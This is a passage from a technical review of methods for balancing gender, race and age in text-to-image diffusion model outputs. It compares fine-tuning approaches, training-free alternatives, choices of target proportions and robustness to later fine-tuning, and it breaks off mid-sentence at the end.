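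Yesiltepe and colleagues define a useful measure of how far an edit shifts the proportions of professions that should stay the same:

$$\xi = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big|\delta^{(p)}_{\text{edited}} - \delta^{(p)}_{\text{original}}\big|, \qquad \delta = \frac{r_{\text{ideal}} - r_{\text{actual}}}{r_{\text{ideal}}}$$

Here $r$ is one group's share of the images. Because $\delta$ is signed, $\xi$ reflects reversals that the bias score does not. If an unedited profession went from 30 percent women to 70 percent, its bias score would stay at 0.40, but its contribution to $\xi$ would be 0.80.

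They give no values for $\xi$, however. They report the average pixel shift instead, which is the distance between the original and edited models' images from the same noise. They measured it on 250 images for each of nine professions that the edit was not meant to change:

| Method | Average over nine professions | CEO | Teacher | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 85 | 55 | 98 | 95 |
| UCE | 107 | 100 | 147 | 91 |
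| TIME | 126 | 112 | 127 | 102 |

MIST had the smallest pixel shift for every profession except "farmer". This is good evidence that it changes other images less. But a new background can change as many pixels as a change of gender, so the pixel shift does not show how much the proportions changed in professions that MIST did not edit.

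## Changing the U-Net, and how the places to intervene compare

The key and value matrices are only a small part of the U-Net. Training adapters on more of its layers, including those that process only image features, gives much finer control over the image. Shen and colleagues measured the benefit by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 four times with the same losses, changing only the component they trained.

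### The same losses with different components

| Component trained | Numbers trained | Gender bias | CLIP-T | CLIP-I | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.67 ± 0.29 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Five soft tokens | 3,840 | 0.24 ± 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | about 8.3 million | 0.23 ± 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | about 10 million | 0.22 ± 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
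| Text encoder and U-Net | about 18.3 million | 0.17 ± 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The bias scores depend surprisingly little on how many parameters are trained. The ± figures show the spread over the 50 test occupations, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.03, so the differences between 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24 are too small to be meaningful. Training both networks did somewhat better, but its 0.05 advantage over training the U-Net alone is only about twice the standard error of the difference. The comparison also includes only one trained model per component, so a second training run might change the order.

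Fine-tuning the U-Net with adapters gave almost the same gender bias as fine-tuning the text encoder, but kept images far more similar to the original model's images from the same noise. On these numbers, the U-Net looks like a better choice.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless recommend training the prompt or the text encoder first. They noticed that some faces from the fine-tuned U-Net had worse skin texture, and that the classifier assigned some faces to one gender when a person would see the other.

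### How the U-Net can mislead the classifier

Lowering a prompt's gender bias from 0.67 to 0.22 requires at least 22 percent of its images to change label, because each percentage point that moves from the larger group to the smaller lowers the score by 0.02. The text-encoder adapters had to change about as many labels, but their images differed much more from the originals.

One harmless explanation is that the U-Net processes the features of each image, so its adapters can leave most images alone. The text encoder outputs the same vectors for every noise draw, so adjusting them alters all the images for a prompt, including those that already fit the target. If the images that change label keep a CLIP similarity of 0.6 to their originals, the other images would need a similarity of about 0.82 with the text-encoder adapters and 0.99 with the U-Net adapters to produce the reported averages.

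But the U-Net could get the same average of 0.90 by slightly changing every face it needs to relabel. The losses favor this, because the smallest change that switches the label best satisfies both the alignment loss and the image-preservation loss. Small pixel changes are known to be able to alter an image classifier's output without altering what a person sees.

How easily training can find such changes depends on what it controls. The text encoder gives the U-Net 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, which stay the same at every sampling step. The frozen U-Net turns these vectors into features it learned from captioned pictures. Shifting the vectors can produce longer hair or a different face, but it is poorly suited to producing a particular pattern of pixels on a cheek.

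Adapters on the U-Net change the predicted noise directly. Their effect can vary across the image, and also across sampling steps because the U-Net receives the step number as an input. They could leave the early steps unchanged, so that a man's face forms as before, and add faint cues to the skin near the end. This is consistent with a timing test in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, where adjusting the prompt's vectors early in sampling changed the image coherently, while late adjustments mainly changed local details.

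Average similarity scores can't show whether the label changes reflect superficial differences in the images or more worrying ones. A simple check would be to report the scores separately for images that changed label and images that kept it. If the relabelled images also scored about 0.90, the changes would probably be superficial.

### How strong the case against the U-Net is

The evidence for both faults consists of selected example images. One set shows the skin texture of faces from several occupations. In the other, the lead author alone marked the faces whose predicted gender did not match his perception. Shen and colleagues give no rate for either fault and no comparable count for the text encoder.

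Even a few faces that people see as men but the classifier counts as women would change the ranking. If this happened in 5 percent of all images for a mostly male occupation, the true gender bias would be 0.10 higher than measured, which for the U-Net would mean 0.32 instead of 0.22. The reported score comes from a separately trained classifier, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

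Later measurements don't settle the question of image quality either. *LightFair* scored several methods using one network that predicts how people rate an image's appearance and another that detects visible artefacts. Its version of Shen and colleagues' method probably trained both the text encoder and the U-Net.

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender | Changes the U-Net? | Appearance (higher is better) | Artefacts (lower is better) |
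|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 4.78 | 2.65 |
| Shen and colleagues | Probably | 4.38 | 2.86 |
| Fair Mapping | No | 4.34 | 2.90 |
| ITI-GEN | No | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| *LightFair* | No | 4.79 | 2.60 |

Shen and colleagues' method lowered the appearance score, but so did Fair Mapping and ITI-GEN, which change only the prompt's vectors. The loss of quality may therefore have causes other than changes to the U-Net. Isolating the effect of those changes would require computing these scores for all four of Shen and colleagues' versions.

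A human rating study could answer both questions. Raters would see images that the original model and each fine-tuned version generated from the same prompts and noise, without knowing which version produced an image or how the classifier labelled it. They would record the gender they perceive and rate how natural the skin looks. Having several raters per image would show how often people disagree with one another, and their ratings of the original model's images would give a baseline for how often they disagree with the classifier. With 1,000 images per version, the study could measure an error rate of 5 percent to within about 1.4 percentage points. It would also show whether training both networks still gives the lowest bias when people, rather than the classifier, label the images.

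Until there is such a study, fine-tuning the text encoder rather than the U-Net is a sensible precaution. It sacrifices almost nothing in measured gender balance, and there is a plausible reason for the faults in the U-Net's images, although the evidence doesn't show that these faults are common.

### What each place requires

The table compares the places where a developer can intervene.

| What changes | Training signal | Cost | Known failure | Combining and removing |
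|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens before the prompt | Classifier gradient through the sampler | Full sampling and a backward pass in every iteration | Images move furthest from the originals (CLIP-I 0.70) | Leave the tokens out to restore the original |
| Text-encoder adapters, Shen and colleagues | Classifier gradient through the sampler | 384 GPU-hours for the gender run | More faces that blend male and female features when training covers many kinds of prompt | Can be unloaded; training on both attributes together handles gender and race |
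| Text-encoder adapters, *LightFair* | CLIP distances between prompts and generated images | One consumer GPU; no gradient through the sampler | Equal distances don't guarantee equal frequencies | Can be unloaded; gender and race adapters work together |
| Key and value matrices, edited with UCE | Labels of generated images | Under a minute to solve, plus new images in every round | Edits disturb one another and carry over poorly to unlisted occupations | Needs a saved copy of the original matrices |
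| U-Net adapters | Classifier gradient through the sampler | Full sampling and a backward pass in every iteration | Worse skin texture; classifier and viewers can disagree | Can be unloaded; can run beside text-encoder adapters |
| Adapters on both networks | Classifier gradient through the sampler | 14.4 seconds per iteration, probably for this version, in tests by *LightFair* | The U-Net's faults can appear here too | Each network's adapters can be unloaded separately, but they were trained to work together |

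Changes to the text encoder are also limited, because the U-Net must still be able to use its output. *LightFair* reports that some methods for reducing bias in CLIP retrain its text and image encoders together, and that using the resulting text encoder in Stable Diffusion often produces meaningless noise. Retraining only CLIP's image encoder has no effect, because Stable Diffusion doesn't use it to generate images. DEAR, which takes this approach, left every score unchanged.

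### Combining and removing adapters

A developer can simply add together two LoRA adapters for the same weight matrix. With a gender adapter and a race adapter, an input $x$ produces

$$h = W_0x + s_g B_gA_gx + s_r B_rA_rx,$$

where $s_g$ and $s_r$ set the strength of each adapter. Setting a strength to zero removes that adapter. If the developer has already merged an adapter into $W_0$, subtracting the same product restores the original matrix, apart from rounding errors.

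Separately trained adapters are easy to add together, but their combined effect on the images may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The gender adapter in one layer changes the input to the race adapter in the next layer, which was trained without the gender adapter. An adapter for one attribute can also shift the other attribute. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, training for race alone raised gender bias from 0.67 to 0.74. A gender adapter trained on the original model would therefore have more bias to correct when combined with such a race adapter than it had during training.

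*LightFair* trained separate adapters for gender and race, and using them together cut the bias over six combinations of gender and race from 87 to 42 percent of its maximum. Shen and colleagues trained one adapter for both attributes and cut the bias over eight combinations from 84 to 24 percent of its maximum (0.21 to 0.06). Joint training may explain the larger reduction, but the two studies also used different losses, occupations and racial categories.

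Adapters in different networks can also work together, as *LightFair* showed with other methods' U-Nets. The proportions need measuring again after adapters are combined, because two corrections that each work alone might together overshoot the target.

### Models that use a transformer

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, an open model from Black Forest Labs, replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes the image as a sequence of patches. The alignment loss can be used unchanged because it depends only on the finished images. FlowBP-Sparse, a close relative of adjusted DFT, has also worked on such models, though it was used to train toward human preferences rather than group proportions.

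Editing the keys and values carries over less directly to these transformers, because the text and the image pass through shared attention layers that update both. After the first layers, the text's keys and values also depend on the image and the sampling step, so a formula that matches them to fixed targets no longer describes the whole network.

Fine-tuning the text encoder should still be possible, but these models often have more than one encoder. FLUX.1 uses CLIP to produce a single vector that summarises the prompt, and T5 to produce a more detailed sequence of vectors. Correcting one encoder might achieve little if the other still carried the same associations.

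Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, provide evidence that CLIP's vector is enough to change gender. They took the CLIP vector for a prompt that names a group, subtracted the vector for the same prompt without the group, and averaged the difference over ten occupations. They then added this direction, $v$, to the vector $e$ of a neutral prompt:

$$e' = e + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. On FLUX.1-dev, images of carpenters switched from men to women at a strength of about 0.75, and images of nurses switched from women to men at about 1.5. Neither occupation was among the ten that defined the direction, and T5's output stayed the same throughout. Sambandham and Schön asked several visual question-answering models whether the images still showed the right occupation. The models' confidence held steady while the gender changed and dropped sharply only above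 a strength of 3.

Directions for gender and race could also be combined by adding them. The sum of the "black" and "female" directions, for example, was close to the "black female" direction, and the cosine similarity between the sum and the combined direction exceeded 0.87 for every such combination. For most combinations, the two produced the requested group at rates within 3 percentage points of each other. This makes it more plausible that separately trained gender and race adapters for the text encoder would work together on FLUX.1, although the experiment trained no adapters.

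The direct evidence from fine-tuning is weaker. *LightFair* describes its method as equally applicable to transformer models, but on free-form captions, gender bias in the transformer model it tested fell only from 0.33 to 0.29. Bias scores for the same kind of captions had a spread of about ±0.25 on version 1.5. If the spread was similar here, the standard error of an average over 30 captions would be about 0.05, larger than the improvement. The low starting bias also left less to correct.

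An adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder would also fit FLUX.1, which uses the same CLIP text encoder, but it might not produce the same proportions. Training tuned the adapter to how Stable Diffusion's U-Net responds to the vectors of all the tokens, whereas FLUX.1 takes only the summary vector from CLIP.

### Methods that leave the weights unchanged

Several methods from 2026 aim at a target distribution without fine-tuning, but most of them add work each time someone generates an image.

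Sambandham and Schön's method adds the least computation, almost none per image. They computed 14 directions in advance, one for each of two genders, four races and their eight combinations. For each image, the developer draws a group from the target distribution and adds its direction to the prompt's vector. They report that this produces more diverse images than two earlier training-free methods, debiasVL and Concept Algebra, while preserving the occupation in the prompt.

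The proportions then depend on how reliably each direction works. If the target is half women and half men, and the "female" direction succeeds in 90 percent of the images it is applied to while the "male" direction always succeeds, 45 percent of the images will show women. A single strength may not suit every occupation either, since a value just above 0.75 would barely be enough for carpenters and too weak for nurses.

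TES, the method in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, instead adjusts the prompt's vectors separately for each image. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it lowered gender bias from 0.85 to 0.26 over six occupations. *LightFair*, which uses fine-tuning, reached 0.33 on the same model and occupations, but the difference of 0.07 is smaller than *LightFair*'s reported variation of ±0.10.

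TES needs CLIP's image encoder during sampling, although the paper presents the method as free of retraining and auxiliary modules. Generating each image takes noticeably longer because TES updates the vectors repeatedly, and each update requires a backward pass through CLIP, the image decoder and the noise-prediction network.

*Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (Luan, Ng and Ling, 2026) presents a method that optimises a whole batch at once. The method adds a small perturbation at each sampling step, chosen to bring the batch's group proportions close to the target. A penalty on the size of the perturbations keeps the images realistic. The developer can change the target without retraining, which is most useful when targets change often. However, every new batch needs repeated forward and backward passes through the sampler, including the links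 between steps, which adjusted DFT drops.

The method was tested on models that generate images without a prompt, so its performance on text-to-image models is unknown. As with changes to the U-Net, it could also satisfy the classifier without changing the group a person sees. Small perturbations that act directly on the latent could do this, and the size penalty favours small changes.

A developer can also generate extra images and select from them. This works even with a commercial model that is available only through a web service. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, developed algorithms that meet a target distribution without knowing the model's own proportions:

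1. Draw a list of groups from the target distribution, one for each image the user wants.
2. Generate images and classify them until there are enough of every group on the list.
3. Return images that match the list.

If the classifier is accurate, the generated images follow the target proportions exactly, and the images within each group are distributed as in the original model. Smith and colleagues try to approximate this ideal by fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on recent image models, including Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev. They note that asking for a group in the prompt can fail because models don't always follow the instruction.

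The cost depends on how rare a group is. Let $p_i$ be the model's share of group $i$ and $q_i$ the target share. A single image requires $\sum_i q_i/p_i$ generated images on average, and a large set requires about $\max_i q_i/p_i$ per image. With equal shares of women and men as the target, this gives:

| Women in the model's output | Generated per image, single request | Generated per image, large set |
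|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 10.5 | 10 |

A second algorithm reduces the number of images by accepting a chosen distance from the target.

Selection can't train the model to fool the classifier, because it doesn't change the model. But classification errors matter more when a group is rare. If 5 percent of the images show women and the classifier is wrong for 2 percent of each gender, about 28 percent of the images it labels as women will show men. A set selected to be half women would then contain only about 36 percent women.

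Whether selection uses less computation than fine-tuning depends on how many images the developer needs. Suppose an image takes two GPU-seconds and the original model produces 20 percent women. Selecting a large set that is half women then requires generating 1.5 extra images for each one delivered, which adds three GPU-seconds. The 384 GPU-hours of Shen and colleagues' gender run would cover that extra generation for about 460,000 delivered images. Beyond that number, fine-tuning would use less computation, provided the first training run succeeded.

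## How closely the proportions are met, and where they hold

In the main test of the distributional alignment loss, Shen and colleagues balanced gender and race together, aiming for equal shares of all eight combinations. They trained the text-encoder adapters on the 1,000 training occupations, used another 10 for validation, and measured the result on the 50 test occupations, which included "senator" and "machine offbearer". The separate evaluation classifiers scored 60 images per prompt for gender, 80 for race and 160 for the combinations.

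| Trained to balance | Gender bias | Racial bias | Bias over gender-race combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race only | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Joint training reduced each score by more than 70 percent. Balancing one attribute did not improve the balance of the other, so a developer has to include in the target every attribute that matters. The joint run gave better gender balance than the gender-only run, but it also used larger batches, a classifier trained on different photographs and 4,000 more iterations, any of which could explain the difference.

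The methods Shen and colleagues tested for comparison removed much less bias. Adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender", left a gender bias of 0.55 and a racial bias of 0.35 when the sentence addressed both gender and race. Concept Algebra, which removes gender directions from the noise predictions, left a gender bias of 0.47.

### How much imbalance chance would produce

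A perfectly balanced model wouldn't score 0 on this test. Suppose each of 60 images independently has a one-half chance of showing a woman, and let $X$ be the number of women. The bias score is then

$$\left|\frac{X}{60} - \frac{60-X}{60}\right| = \frac{|X-30|}{30}.$$

The standard deviation of $X$ is $\sqrt{60 \times 0.25} = 3.87$, so $(X-30)/30$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.129. For a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, the average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ times the standard deviation. The expected score is therefore about 0.10.

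With $K$ equally likely groups and $n$ images, the difference between two groups' frequencies has a variance of $2/(Kn)$. The same reasoning gives an expected score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{Kn}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi K n}}.$$

This chance score is the lowest average score a model can reach without luck. Subtracting it from the measured score doesn't give the true imbalance that remains, because random errors sometimes cancel an imbalance and sometimes add to it. If the true imbalances also have a bell-shaped distribution around zero, the squares add, so the remaining imbalance is roughly the square root of the difference between the squared measured score and the squared chance score.

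| | Measured after joint training | Expected from chance | Estimated true imbalance | Target share per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Race | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 25% |
| Gender-race combinations | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12.5% |

A true gender imbalance of 0.12 means a split of about 56 to 44, which few users would notice in a handful of images. The eight combinations of gender and race have the lowest imbalance score but are furthest from their target relative to its size. The shares of any two of these groups differ by about 5 percentage points on average, which is two fifths of each group's target share, compared with about a quarter for gender and race separately.

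Chance affects results for single occupations even more, since a balanced model would have a measured gender bias above 0.25 for about one prompt in twenty. Shen and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, the bias rose from 0 to 0.10 for "cardiologist" and fell from 0.23 to 0.01 for "geologist". Neither change is good evidence that the model became more or less balanced for that occupation.

### An unequal target for age

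For the run with an additional target of 75 percent young and 25 percent old people, Shen and colleagues reported the share of old people for each occupation instead of a bias score for age, because a model that met this target exactly would have a bias score of 0.5.

With an age target added, the average share reached 24.8 percent, compared with 20.2 percent in the original model. Balancing only gender and race had lowered it to 14.7 percent, so correcting some attributes can shift others that have no target. The age target didn't make gender or race less balanced (the scores were 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06).

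Shares still varied somewhat around the average from one occupation to another. Their standard deviation fell from 26 percentage points to 9, so many occupations still had shares as low as 16 or as high as 34 percent. With 60 to 160 images per occupation, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 3 to 6 points.

The loss applied the age target within each combination of gender and race so that old people wouldn't be concentrated in one group. But the published shares are for whole occupations, so they don't show whether each combination came close to 25 percent old.

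### Which target to choose

The loss works with any target shares, so somebody has to choose them. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with chief executives in the United States. Women make up 33.0 percent of chief executives and 49.8 percent of the population, while equal shares would set the target at 50.0 percent.

Part of the case for equal shares is that images influence viewers. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) compared portraits from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 with US survey data and found that all three exaggerate existing gender and racial disparities. It argues that image generators should help bring about a more equal future instead of reflecting the present. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) provides some experimental support. In four survey experiments, participants looked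 at six generated images that showed either only men or equal numbers of men and women. On all four questions, people who saw the mixed images gave less biased answers than people who saw no images. Telling participants that an artist had made the images made no significant difference. The experiments didn't test other shares of women, so they don't show that half works better than, say, one third.

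Workforce statistics can be used as a target that reflects who works in each job. Comparing a model's output with them can also show larger errors than comparing it with equal shares. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), 82 percent of US social workers are women, but only 22 percent of those generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 are. A target of 50 percent would more than double the share of women in the images but still leave it 32 points below the real figure.

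Zheng and colleagues object to using workforce shares as the default target. These shares result from education, hiring practices, barriers to promotion and discrimination, and the fact that they are measured accurately doesn't mean images should reproduce them. A picture can also depict a surgeon's work accurately whoever the surgeon is. They do accept workforce shares for simulating a workforce, and other targets for historical scenes.

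For ordinary prompts that name a place, they favour matching the demographic shares of the resident population. They reason that the prompt asks for someone from that society, and that each resident should count equally unless there is a reason to treat them differently. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) also uses population shares for comparison, but for the whole world. Three of the eight image models it tested made more than 80 percent of faces White, while White people make up about 11 percent of the world's population.

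Population shares and equal shares are nearly the same for gender but can differ widely for race. With equal shares over four groups, a group with 5 percent of the population would appear in 25 percent of images, five times its population share. The share each group gets also depends on how the categories are defined, as it did when Shen and colleagues merged race groups. Zheng and colleagues regard both the overrepresentation and the dependence on categories as weaknesses of equal shares.

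One drawback of using population shares as targets is that small groups almost disappear. A group with 1 percent of the population would be absent from 55 percent of sets of 60 images. A developer could guarantee each group a minimum share, but Zheng and colleagues point out that such a rule must also specify which groups it covers, how high the minimum is, and how the other groups divide the remainder. Their measurements are of language models, so only the argument applies to images.

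*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) lets the target vary with the prompt. A developer might want equal shares for "CEO" but not for German soldiers in 1943. Google's Gemini drew criticism for generating racially diverse images of such soldiers. The method takes its target from a reference set of images, such as a balanced face dataset or a sample that matches a census. It measures the largest gap between generated and reference images across many possible groupings, such as gender, race, or both at once.

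Choosing the reference set can be difficult. Jung and colleagues used the top 100 Google image results as the reference for programmers of ENIAC, an early computer whose programmers were women. FairDiffusion, which steers each image toward a gender, came within 0.03 of equal shares and had a gap of 0.32 from the Google images. If those images had all shown women, the gap would have been at least 0.5. The classifier must therefore have counted some people in the reference set as men, and a model trained to match that set would have reproduced the error.

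Jung and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on this measure, using Shen and colleagues' adjusted gradient and LoRA adapters. At each update, the method finds the grouping with the largest gap. Because correcting race could undo earlier progress on gender, it also stores the groupings from previous updates and keeps training on them too. Across seven professions, the gender gap fell from 1.18 to 0.08, and the gap over gender, age and race together fell from 1.89 to 0.25. ITI-GEN, the best of the other methods, reached 0.13 and 0.44. These scores are for the professions the method was applied to, so they don't show whether the improvement transfers to others.

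Shen and colleagues leave the choice of target proportions to the developer. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, would let the user choose equal shares, real-world statistics or a distribution of their own. A language model looks up the statistics, lists its sources, and rewrites the prompt for each group in proportion to the target. For "doctor", one such target was 55 percent White, 20 percent Asian, 6 percent Black and 19 percent other. Nizam and Davis claim that a stated target lets others check the images against it and dispute the choice, but not that any target is correct.

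Fine-tuning makes this harder because the target becomes part of the weights, so everyone who uses the model gets the same target. Developers could publish several adapters and let users choose, but with Shen and colleagues' method each new target requires another full training run. Developers can at least publish the target along with the measured shares, as Nizam and Davis did.

### Other wordings and more than one person

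The test prompts placed 50 new occupations in wording already used to train the adapters. Shen and colleagues also tested the jointly trained model on captions from a large image dataset and on prompts for two or three people. In a separate run, they trained on a mixture of 1,000 occupations, 250 sports, 150 occupations with a style or context, and 40 personal descriptors. The table shows scores before and after fine-tuning.

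| Training prompts | Test prompts | Gender bias | Racial bias | Bias over combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 50 new occupations, same template | 0.67 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| Occupations | 40 free-form captions | 0.60 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Occupations | Two people, all faces | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.08 |
| Occupations | Three people, all faces | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.10 |
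| Mixture | 50 occupations | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.10 | 0.21 → 0.07 |
| Mixture | 50 sports | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 0.19 → 0.08 |
| Mixture | 19 occupations with a style or context | 0.41 → 0.31 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.11 |
| Mixture | 10 personal descriptors | 0.37 → 0.18 | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.17 → 0.07 |

On free-form captions, fine-tuning removed about half of the gender bias but less than a quarter of the racial bias. The contrast was clearest for "A chef in a white coat leans on a table", where gender bias fell from 0.84 to 0.03 but racial bias fell only from 0.45 to 0.32. For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", gender bias also stayed high, at 0.59. Words about places, clothes and styles may bring racial associations that the adapters could not learn to correct from the short training template.

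Given a prompt for a painting of a woman that didn't mention an occupation, the fine-tuned model still generated only women, as it should. More of them were Asian than before fine-tuning, but there was no similar rise in the numbers of Black and Indian women.

Small changes in prompt wording can greatly affect other methods too. debiasVL left a gender bias of 0.98 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Shen and colleagues' longer template, but only 0.38 when they used "A photo of a [occupation]."

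Training on the mixture reduced racial bias more consistently than gender bias. Racial bias fell by about half or more for every kind of prompt, but gender bias for sports was still 0.37, which means that about two thirds of the images show one gender. Gender bias for occupations was also slightly higher than in the run on occupations alone (0.23 compared with 0.16). For prompts with a style or context, gender bias fell from 0.41 to 0.31, but with only 19 prompts this could be chance.

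A method that works on the model's attention seems to transfer better. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) reports a deviation from the target of 0.01 for the gender of CEOs on basic prompts and 0.07 on complex ones, compared with 0.88 and 1.00 for the original model. For race, the method's deviation was 0.02 on basic prompts and 0.05 on complex ones. These results can't be compared directly with Shen and colleagues' because the measure and prompts differ.

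The scores for two and three people count all the faces together, so they don't measure whether the people within an image differ from one another. For example, the two-person score would be 0 if half of the images showed two men and half showed two women. When Shen and colleagues counted only the largest face in each image, gender bias was 0.26 for both two and three people.

Demographic variety within an image remains a problem on newer models. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) shows scenes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in which four earlier methods leave the people alike or change them only slightly. The paper's method adjusts each detected person separately. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning is not among the four, so its performance on such scenes is unknown.

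Before any correction, the skew may also differ between images of one person and images of several. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that both GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 were more balanced by gender when generating several people than when generating one. A developer who measures the skew only in portraits could therefore misjudge how much correction group scenes need.

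### Whether the balance survives later fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a published model again, for example to give it an artistic style. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, tested whether gender edits survive this. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE, the method that changes the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, and then fine-tuned the edited model in four ways:

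- Full fine-tuning updated all the weights, using 1,220 captioned images in the style of the anime series Naruto.
- LoRA trained low-rank adapters on the text encoder with the same images.
- DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, also trained only the text encoder on these images.
- DreamBooth taught the model particular objects and pets from three to five pictures each.

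For each of six professions, He and colleagues then generated 30 images and classified gender with CLIP. Their measure of damage, $\Delta$, is the absolute difference between the edited model's result and the result after further fine-tuning. $\Delta$ averaged 0.115 for full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, and 0.057 for DreamBooth. They conclude that all four weaken the edit.

These averages are weak evidence of damage. Two sets of 30 images from the same balanced model would differ by about 0.10 on average if they were generated from independent noise. He et al. also write that DreamBooth added a new token and froze all the existing weights. If so, DreamBooth can't have changed the images for a prompt such as "CEO", and its 0.057 is random variation.

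Their results are easier to interpret as bias scores. The paper defines its gender measure as a deviation from parity, with 0 as perfect balance, but the printed values look like plain shares of one gender, since the edited model averages 0.55. Reading them as shares and converting them gives these averages:

| Later fine-tuning | Gender bias without the UCE edit | Gender bias with the UCE edit |
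|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Full | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| LoRA | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| DoRA | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| DreamBooth | 0.57 | 0.19 |

With 30 images, a balanced model would score about 0.15, so the edited model's 0.09 was partly luck and some increase was likely in any case. The scores after full fine-tuning and LoRA are higher than chance would easily explain, which suggests that both eroded the edit somewhat. But every edited model was still at most half as biased as the unedited model given the same fine-tuning, so the edit's effect on gender seems to have been partly lost rather than reversed. LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally badly, so these results don't support the recommendation to choose LoRA to preserve an edit.

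Other kinds of edit may be more fragile. He and colleagues also used UCE to remove unsafe content, and the number of unsafe images rose from 2 to 11 out of 50 after LoRA fine-tuning.

The study didn't test the distributional alignment loss or any other fine-tuning on generated images, and its gender results cover only UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The finding doesn't automatically extend to Shen and colleagues' adapters, because they change the text encoder rather than the matrices UCE edits. The LoRA and DoRA runs changed only the vectors that enter those matrices, but the same training would act directly on the text encoder. If someone fine-tuned only the U-Net, the adapters would stay intact, but the U-Net might respond differently to the text encoder's vectors.

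A developer who fine-tunes a balanced model again should measure the proportions afterwards, using more than 30 images per prompt. The gender bias score expected from chance alone is 0.15 with 30 images per prompt and 0.05 with 250.

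## What happens to the rest of the image

Fine-tuning toward target proportions has to change some of the people in the images. It can also change their clothes, their surroundings and the quality of the picture. Three effects can occur together:

- **Intended changes to the person.** A man becomes a woman, with a different face and perhaps different hair.
- **Changes in correlated content.** If the original model tends to show female doctors at desks and male doctors in operating theatres, more women will mean more desks.
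- **Damage unrelated to any group.** Skin turns blotchy, a cartoon becomes noisier, or a street scene fits its prompt less well.

### What similarity scores mix together

CLIP-I and DINO similarity fall with all three effects, because each compares one vector for the whole new image with one for the whole original. Let $c$ be the fraction of images in which the person changes group, $s_c$ the average similarity of those images to their originals, and $s_k$ the average similarity of the rest. The reported score is

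$$c\,s_c + (1-c)\,s_k.$$

Suppose a third of the images change from men to women and have a similarity of 0.6, while the others have 0.9. The average is 0.80, but a model that redrew every background without changing anyone's gender could also score 0.80.

The gender experiment of Shen and colleagues shows how hard the scores are to interpret:

| Method | Gender bias | CLIP-I | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
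| Original model | 0.67 | – | – |
| Concept Algebra | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Text-encoder adapters | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Sentence added to the prompt | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| debiasVL | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

UCE kept its images similar to the originals partly because it changed so few people. Shen and colleagues note that showing more people from minority groups requires some visual changes. But the added sentence and debiasVL changed the images most and improved balance little or not at all, so a low similarity score doesn't always mean that a method improved balance.

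*LightFair* describes its drop in CLIP-I as an expected trade-off. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its gender adapter scored 0.80 and its race adapter 0.86, but the two together scored 0.63. More images have to change when both attributes have targets. The adapters might also interfere with each other, and the average score doesn't separate these two effects.

The scores can miss small faults too, such as the damaged skin texture from the U-Net adapters, which had a CLIP-I of 0.90.

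### Comparing women with women and men with men

A cleaner test is to generate a large set of images from each model, sort both sets by group, and compare the images within each group. For a feature such as a white coat, let $r_g$ be its frequency in group $g$ before training and $r'_g$ its frequency afterwards. If the group's share of the images goes from $p_g$ to $q_g$, the overall change in the feature's frequency is

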